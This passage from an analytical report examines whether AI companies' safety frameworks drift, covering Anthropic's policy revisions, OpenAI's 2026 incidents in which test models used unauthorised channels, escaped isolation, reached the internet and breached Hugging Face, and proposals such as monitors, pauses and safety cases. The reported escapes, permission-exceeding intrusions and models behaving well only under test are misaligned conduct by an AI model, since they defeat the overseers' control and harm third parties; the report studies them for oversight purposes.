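- erosion of independent oversight, as a regulator and the companies it regulates grow comfortable with each other

Their example of structural secrecy is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where information about the danger existed but did not reach anyone who could use it. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

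For AI, Barkett and colleagues cite competition between companies and between the United States and China, reliance on benchmarks that miss worrying behaviour, safety researchers who publicly resigned, and frameworks that companies write, apply and enforce themselves. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries.

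This evidence is suggestive at best. The paper uses three historical cases chosen because each ended in a well-documented disaster, so they can't show how often the same habits cause no serious harm. The paper acknowledges this, as well as a deeper problem, which is that the resignations and revised frameworks are consistent with normalization but "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions." It adds that AI companies, unlike NASA in 1985, employ many people who worry about exactly these problems.

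One proposed way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance is to go through the revisions to their frameworks in order and record the direction of each change. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, and thresholds should become more qualified or stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and the clauses about competitors should become more entrenched.

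### Applying the test to Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's changelog is detailed enough for a rough attempt.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests every six months instead of three; sixfold buffer dropped; wider exception for rivals | Threshold for AI research added |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes |
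| 2.2 (May 2025) | More insiders excluded from the security standard | None |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause pledge, lower AI-research threshold and promise of security against states dropped | Regular risk reports; public roadmap |
| 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026) | AI-research threshold clarified in the sense that is harder for a model to reach | Trust may request outside review |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI-research threshold narrowed; full risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

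Some of the loosening in 2024 reflected what Anthropic had learned. It had found that testing every three months made its teams hurry, and that nobody could confidently predict a sixfold buffer. It also admitted small breaches, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In the later rows, the stricter changes mostly concern what Anthropic must publish or whom it must consult, while the looser ones concern what it must do before going ahead. Clauses about competitors went from a narrow emergency exception in 2023 to the policy's organising idea in 2026. Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to produce this kind of change.

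But their coding scheme has a weakness. It counts added qualifications to a threshold as a sign of learning, even when they make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic added such qualifications to its AI-research threshold twice in 2026, for sensible reasons.

The timing of Anthropic's policy changes is awkward for the company. It excluded insiders from its security standard eight days before the standard first applied, and narrowed the AI-research threshold a week before it had to report against it. Version 3 took effect on the day in February that staff began using Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the one Anthropic had struggled to clear two weeks earlier. Events on the same date may be unrelated, however. Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use that day too, but the company had drafted at least part of the new policy before the meeting, since one of the roadmap's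 goals is dated 19 February. People also find faults in a rule when they have to apply it, which could explain the timing of the changes. But if Anthropic had only been fixing bad wording, some of its corrections to the AI-research threshold should have made the threshold easier to cross, and none did.

Competition explains most of this, whether or not familiarity played a part. The engineers Vaughan studied came to believe that damaged seals were safe. Anthropic, by contrast, said in 2026 that the danger was growing and that leaving the field to others would be worse. A company that had never grown used to the risks could reason the same way, and so could one that only wanted to keep its customers. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose can't distinguish these cases, because it counts a response to competition as a sign of normalization.

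Familiarity is easier to find in the safety arguments themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with the company's earlier models that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing goals of its own) is unlikely in the new ones. By the 3/*n* rule, even a dozen earlier models without the problem would rule out only a rate above roughly one in four, and only if the company could be sure it would have noticed the problem. Anthropic also cites experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models badly, and a direct assessment of the new models. But a clean record seems to become stronger evidence with every release, whether or not the other evidence does.

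If competition loosened the frameworks, they should tighten again when rivals become more careful, as Anthropic promises in its policy's clause on matching rivals. If they loosened because people inside the companies have come to feel safe, a rival's caution would make little difference, and it would probably take a frightening incident to change their minds.

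## What AI companies tightened after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. If companies had loosened their limits because they felt safe, such an alarming incident should have made them stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the months that followed. OpenAI published an account in August, so outsiders can check what its staff knew beforehand.

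### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI barred many of the models it was training and testing from using the internet or communicating with one another. Weeks before the intrusion, its staff saw signs that models were breaking these limits. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Sabin's description of the company's technical report in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

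| 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same channel | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
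| 4–5 July | Agents' activity put an internal service out of action | The security team fixed the faults it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping evaluations and investigated |

By 8 July, agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it, and OpenAI announced its involvement five days later. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's post from the same day says "should have".

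The decision of 27 June fits the pattern from the near-miss experiments, in which people took more risk after events that did no harm. The staff had a warning but no visible damage, and they carried on. The July restart fits less well, because a near miss can only reassure people who know about it, and the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been sending each other messages. They treated the outage as a broken service and repaired it. Vaughan called this kind of failure structural secrecy. It needs a different remedy, because teaching managers to take near misses seriously does little good if they never hear about them.

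Before the incident, OpenAI already used AI systems to read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them mainly on training and on models its staff used for work, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. As with Boeing's software for the 737 MAX, the strictest checks applied to the activities judged dangerous.

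There is some evidence that the release schedule put pressure on testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said no extra precautions followed. Marcus is a long-standing critic of OpenAI, but the Times had seen the messages.

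The warnings may also have started before May. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited an employee's remark to Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while." If so, staff had more time to get used to them. A single anonymous remark can't establish that, and the senator asked OpenAI for a full list of incidents.

The isolation rule itself never changed, but staff tolerated breaches of it for about six weeks without evidence that the breaches were safe. By the four questions used throughout this report, that is drift in practice. Regulators might never have heard about it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Europe's duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only.

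### OpenAI's two slowdowns

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the incident, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It delayed Astra and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

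In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI named both events as the reasons for its first slowdown. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested smaller ones. According to Inquirer Plus, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if models' abilities outstripped "the pace of safety and alignment".

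The new rules for alerts probably mattered more than the two-week pause. OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. When the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. This reversed the burden of proof that *Challenger*'s engineers faced, because staff had to show that it was safe to continue.

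This was learning, since evidence of danger led to a stricter limit. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company has to pay for that large expense even in years when the monitors find nothing.

Some of the slowdown was brief or partial. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* shows that OpenAI had announced Astra by 3 September, within four weeks of delaying it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Research as a whole had therefore not stopped, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because many of the experiments could have been the small tests it wanted before a large run.

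Altman also sounded fairly relaxed in early September. "It has all gone quite well so far," he told Axios (2026), adding that AI had gone better than people expected. He was speaking about AI's development in general. He also said the challenge grows as models become more capable, though the tools for meeting it have improved too.

On 20 September, an internal research model got past OpenAI's restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the improvements made since July had not been enough. The mechanism for shutting the model down also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

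But OpenAI responded very differently from how it had in June. After its monitors caught the model, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. These dates come from a report that OpenAI published on 18 November, summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). By then it had a central system that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If that system broke down, output from its most advanced research models would also stop.

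OpenAI's responses to warnings in June and September are the best evidence that the July incident changed how the company behaves. In June, staff learned that models were communicating when they shouldn't and let the test run. In September, the company stopped its most important work after a breach that appears to have been much smaller than July's. One reason for caution is that politicians and reporters were watching OpenAI closely by September, which also made ignoring the warning much riskier for the company.

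### Four chief executives on one Saturday

Anthropic also revealed in late July that its models had made unauthorised intrusions during tests, and Meta said that its models had hacked real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during tests of hacking ability, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition prompted by the incidents. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks but disclosed the pause only around the start of September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

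On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their strongest models. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns another large AI developer, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

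The four had not agreed on how much to slow down. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led Chinese ones, since going further would let China pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

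The companies had several reasons to speak when they did. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. People who were not personally worried about their models could have made the same statements because they feared a crackdown.

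One fairly concrete commitment was Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. The company has since begun working with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Outside evaluators would be useful against the kind of failure OpenAI had in May, provided they can report a warning beyond the team that first sees it.

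### Anthropic's delay

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

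This is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity simply makes people calmer. These employees had more contact with the models than anyone else, but that contact included seeing models misbehave. People in the gambling experiments also became more cautious once they had seen the large loss.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, puts the delay at six weeks or more and quotes Amodei's reason, which was mainly to protect the model's weights better and align the model more reliably. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved staff to safety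 work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei insisted neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. In February it had checked Mythos Preview for only 24 hours before letting staff use it. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

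How much it slows things depends on how quickly one generation of models can help to build the next. If that takes 90 days, the wait stretches it to 104, and progress slows by about 13%. If AI speeds up the work so much that it takes 30 days, the cycle becomes 44 days and progress slows by about 32%. Even if the work took no time at all, the wait would allow at most

365 / 14 ≈ 26 generations a year.

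A fixed wait therefore matters little now but matters more as research accelerates, which is when testers would most need the time. The actual slowdown would be smaller than these figures because older models can continue research during the two weeks.

### Judgement without a promise

Anthropic slowed down nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. Its supporters take this as evidence that good judgement can replace a binding rule, since the company waited even though no clear threshold required it to and waiting was costly. It delayed its next model partly to protect its weights, although the February policy had reduced the highest levels of protection to advice for the whole industry. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

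Critics can reply that six weeks is short and that Anthropic made the announcement less than three weeks after a filing for its planned share sale. The timing is a reason for suspicion, since a reputation for care might well please investors and lawmakers, but it doesn't tell us much about motive. Delaying a new product is an odd way to raise a share price, and OpenAI had gone further by postponing its own listing.

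The stronger criticism is that the race continued. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also described building smarter AI as "imperative". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, had said of OpenAI's August slowdown that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

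A company that relies on judgement can decide differently next time. By the start of December, Anthropic had not restored the pause pledge to its written policy, and nothing in the policy would have stopped it from starting pre-training in November as planned. The supporters' case would be much stronger if the security work was still unfinished in January and Anthropic waited longer. If it starts as soon as January arrives, the delay will look more like a scheduling decision.

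The events also offer some evidence about whether competition or a false sense of safety had loosened the companies' limits. OpenAI tightened its rules within days of the July incident, before any rival had announced a slowdown, so the shock itself seems to have mattered. Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents involving its own models. Its November delay followed no new incident but came after its main rivals had publicly backed a slower pace, as one would expect if competition had been keeping it from slowing down. Both explanations could be true. The models were also becoming more capable throughout, which was itself a good reason for more caution.

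### How long caution lasts

By early December, the companies had been more cautious for less than five months. In other fields, caution has often faded over years, so this period is too short to show much about whether theirs will last.

Floods give the clearest measurements, because many places flood and insurers keep records. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher found that Americans bought about 9% more flood insurance in the year after their community flooded. Purchases then declined steadily, and the effect was gone after about nine years, even though floods had not become less likely. In communities that had not flooded but received the same television news, the increase was only a third as large, which suggests that people learn less from other people's disasters than from their own.

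Organisations can forget too, though this is harder to measure. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that drug companies focus on safety after a serious error and gradually return to other goals as time passes.

NASA's record suggests that repairs made after an accident last longer than the caution that follows it. After *Challenger*, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed, and the boosters never caused another accident. But its managers again got used to a fault, this time foam falling from the fuel tank, and NASA lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*. It then spent more than two years changing the tank, but a large piece of foam broke off on the next flight, in July 2005, and NASA stopped flying for another year. OpenAI's second breach, in September, followed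 much the same course as the 2005 foam loss over a shorter period, because the first repair was incomplete and the company was still alert enough to stop.

Caution has also lasted when the people being restricted could not lift the restrictions themselves. The Air Force placed restrictions on Patriot crews in 2003, and similar ones were still in force 14 years later. Boeing waited about six years to regain part of its authority to certify each new 737 MAX.

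On this evidence, the parts of OpenAI's response built into its computer systems, such as the isolation of models and the central stop control, are the most likely to last through a few years without an incident. The 30-minute rule is more likely to lapse because it depends on tired people being willing to halt expensive work over an alarm that is probably false. The monitoring is vulnerable because, if it finds nothing for two years, someone will ask why the company still devotes so much computing power to it, as NASA's managers once asked about software tests that kept finding little.

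## Ways to hold a safety limit in place

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule for alerts and can drop it without asking anyone, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An anchor is a law, a fixed number, an outside veto or any other device that makes a safety limit hard to loosen without evidence. Other industries have used most of the anchors that people now propose for AI, so there is a record of how they fail.

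### Numbers fixed in advance

After the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent several years debating how safe a nuclear plant has to be. It published its answer in August 1986 as a set of safety goals, which started from the risks people already faced. An American's chance of dying in an accident of any kind was about 5 in 10,000 a year. The NRC wanted reactor accidents to add at most a thousandth to this for people living within a mile of a plant:

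5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000,000 per year.

It set a similar goal for cancer. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers use a substitute goal that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. They list the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could damage the core, and add up their probabilities.

A fixed limit prevents the drift that can occur when each decision is judged against the last one. NASA's reviewers compared new O-ring damage with damage they had already accepted, whereas nuclear engineers compare a plant's total risk with a figure that has hardly changed in decades. Under NRC guidance from 1998, a plant's owner may make a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by up to 1 in 100,000, but normally only if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. Small increases therefore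 can't add up indefinitely, as they can when AI companies judge each release by its marginal risk.

The weak point is the calculation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five cores had melted, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The American goals never covered most of the world's reactors, and Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous, so this record doesn't prove the American calculations wrong. But Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators, is a reason to distrust any calculation that treats failures as independent.

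In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare two kinds of limit for AI. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of a very costly cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to check, so they advise companies to state a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They think regulators have the best claim to set the risk threshold.

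Companies mostly skipped the first step. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. None stated how much risk could acceptably remain after safeguards, and none described a process for estimating probabilities. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but anyone can check this finding. One objection is that people would dispute any number a company published, and the three reply that such dispute is largely the point of publishing one.

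A risk budget shows what such a number would demand. Suppose a government allowed AI a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and five developers each released four models a year:

1/10,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = 1/200,000 per release.

A sixth developer would cut everyone's share to 1 in 240,000, so someone has to track how the risk is divided. The yearly limit isn't especially strict. Over a century it would allow a total risk of about 1%, and one year of risk at that level would use up the strictest limit derived from the 2023 polling.

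No present test can show a figure as small as 1 in 200,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record would need 600,000 comparable releases. Testers look for dangerous abilities instead, but as Collman and colleagues point out, a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with more time or skill may get more out of it. Suppose every new model has some dangerous ability, testers miss it 1 time in 100, and 1 in 100 of those misses ends in catastrophe. The risk per release is then

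1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,

which is 20 times the allowance. To fit within it, testers could miss only 1 ability in 2,000. Showing that they were this good would take about 6,000 trials, without a single miss, on models already known to be dangerous. Nobody has 6,000 such models, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The chance that a missed ability ends in catastrophe is a guess in any case.

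For now, the budget can't be used to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. It can still expose assumptions, because a company claiming to be within its share would have to say how often it thinks its tests miss a problem. But staff might start from the number they need and work backwards, which may be how NASA's managers arrived at their figure of 1 in 100,000.

### Proof of safety for each new model

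A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. When a regulator requires one, doubt counts against going ahead. This stops another year without an accident from becoming a reason to relax, and it would have helped Thiokol's engineers on the night before *Challenger*'s last flight.

Britain adopted the approach for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Since the early 1990s, an operator has needed the regulator to accept its safety case before running a platform in British waters.

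The British armed forces also used safety cases, with a worse result. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod that missed the fire hazard. A safety case is supposed to show that a system is safe without relying on its clean record. But the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing this one had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

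The burden of proof can also shift while the written rule stays the same. In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff suspected dangerous cracks at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense, and that it seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant.

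A strict version for AI would require fresh evidence for every model. A developer could cite its earlier models only after showing that the new one resembles them in the ways that matter, so Anthropic could rely much less on earlier models' behaviour than it did in its August risk report. If nobody yet knows how to write a convincing case for the strongest models, the rule would stop them altogether. Collman and colleagues would probably welcome that, since they want companies to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its benefits. For someone who thinks that the risk is small and that delay leads to deaths, it is the best argument against a strict burden of proof.

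### Rules for loosening a limit

An amendment rule sets the procedure for changing any safety limit. It may require published reasons, a waiting period, or the consent of someone outside the company. It works best against attempts to loosen a limit when a deadline is near.

A company could promise to wait 90 days between announcing a looser limit and relying on it, while letting stricter limits take effect at once. If Anthropic had made this promise, the narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, so Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard that May. The narrower AI-research threshold of 8 July 2026 would have applied from 6 October, so a report on the company's models as of 15 July would have had to use the older threshold. If both changes were sensible corrections, the company would have had to wait three months to use them.

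Since 1987, the US Clean Water Act has generally prevented a factory's new discharge permit from being looser than its last one, a principle called anti-backsliding. The exceptions include technical mistakes in the old permit and new information that would have justified a looser limit at the time, but not a competitor's dirtier discharge. In effect, the law distinguishes between loosening a limit because regulators have learned something and letting it drift.

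A rule like this can encourage a company to set a weak limit from the start, to avoid trouble if it later wants to loosen it. The rule can also fail to cover changes to the commitments that support a limit. Collman and colleagues compared versions of Anthropic's policy and noticed that the company still promised to pause but had dropped its 2023 commitment to plan its finances for a pause. That promise is harder to keep if a company hasn't saved for a pause.

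A waiting period delays a change to a safety limit but does not require evidence that the change is justified. The five countries that left the landmine treaty only had to wait six months. Requiring an outside body's consent is a stronger safeguard, but AI companies have been reluctant to grant that power. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes but did not need its agreement. A company that can rewrite its safety limits can usually also rewrite the rule for amending them, unless that rule is set by a contract or statute.

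### Evaluators, investigators and reports of near misses

In 2008, engineers at the company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres. The plant's design assumed 5.7 metres. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher wall before the tsunami struck in 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry, in which serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Independent reviewers are meant to catch both this and the structural secrecy that kept early warnings at OpenAI from reaching its leaders.

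Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators, like the outsiders now working inside Anthropic. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert at the University of Wyoming, thinks the comparison leaves out the important part, bank examiners' power to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she pointed out that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed in September could investigate and publish but not stop a model's training or release. If the company also picked them and controlled what they saw, Hill thought, they would look much like an internal compliance department.

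Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security firm XBOW and has tested unreleased models, confirmed that testers like him have no veto. He thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before a release. That would have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue without full information. But Anthropic's own judgement stood despite METR's doubts about its August report.

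Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), made a similar point. She said evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what evaluators find.

Even evaluators with real power may not use it. Hill acknowledged that bank examiners have missed major failures, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for years can become as used to a hazard as they are, so it would make sense to rotate evaluators and have someone other than the company pay them.

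Accident investigators avoid some of this because they come from outside and leave when they finish. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, partly so it could criticise the regulator. The board can't change rules, but it publishes its findings, and the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations. After the first 737 MAX crashes, it examined the FAA's assumptions as well as Boeing's. AI has no equivalent body, and most of what outsiders know about the July intrusion comes from OpenAI.

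However, investigators usually start work after the harm has happened. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane crashed.

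The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the FAA, which can punish them. In return for a prompt report, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

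Incident reporting helps keep people from gradually coming to treat near misses as proof of safety, because analysts see hundreds of similar events where each crew saw one. It can't measure how common such events are, since reporting is voluntary. For AI, the obvious incidents to report are escapes from isolated environments, disabled monitors and agents that exceed their permissions. Companies would worry that reports could lead to lawsuits or give away research secrets. A reporting body would need to protect them from some of these risks, or it would hear only about incidents that had already leaked.

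### What the laws require when a framework changes

Three sets of rules now cover the safety frameworks of the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach without endorsing any bill. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

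| | When a company changes its framework | Who sets the limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | The company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The company | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | It must give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why | The company, which must define measurable levels of risk and justify them | Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company or restrict or withdraw its model |

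None of the three laws, in New York, California and Europe, sets the limit. New York came closest with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but legislators removed the ban in a deal with the governor. Europe's regulator can at least act when it disagrees with a company's judgement, which California's can't.

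Requiring a company to explain changes to its safety framework is useful because outsiders can compare its reasons with the evidence, but California's SB 53 lets the company publish them after the change. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and nothing in it prevented this. The law does fine companies for breaking their current frameworks. For a firm with billions in revenue, the embarrassment matters more than the fine, but both give it a reason to promise little.

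The definition of an incident is also narrow and would leave out many near misses. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without anyone being hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

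Lawsuits can restrain a company even where no statute sets a limit. Kierans and colleagues recall an American case from 1932 in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't carry one. Similarly, if an AI company loosens its safeguards because rivals have, a court need not accept the rivals' conduct as a defence. But a court acts after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, even though the damage could exceed the cap.

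### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law for developers at or near the frontier. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports, it would rest on five principles:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its release, internal use or training
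- evaluators work inside every frontier company
- a "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement
- the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The power to block is the most important addition, because it would put the final decision outside the company, as Hill wanted. Amodei argued that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defected could endanger the public. The government could act only against an "unacceptable risk", so the use of this power would depend heavily on who defined that term and how. Amodei asked for a well-defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

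For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. A 90-day wait would lower the maximum from 26 generations of models a year to about four. But a company could avoid the wait by calling its new model a minor update, much as Boeing avoided the rule for catastrophic failures by classifying a failure as major.

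Amodei also wants the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz), so that states could set stricter rules in most areas. He would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but calls Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he wouldn't consider it enough to match them.

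OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on numerical limits to superintelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but the burden of proof would be on a company to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

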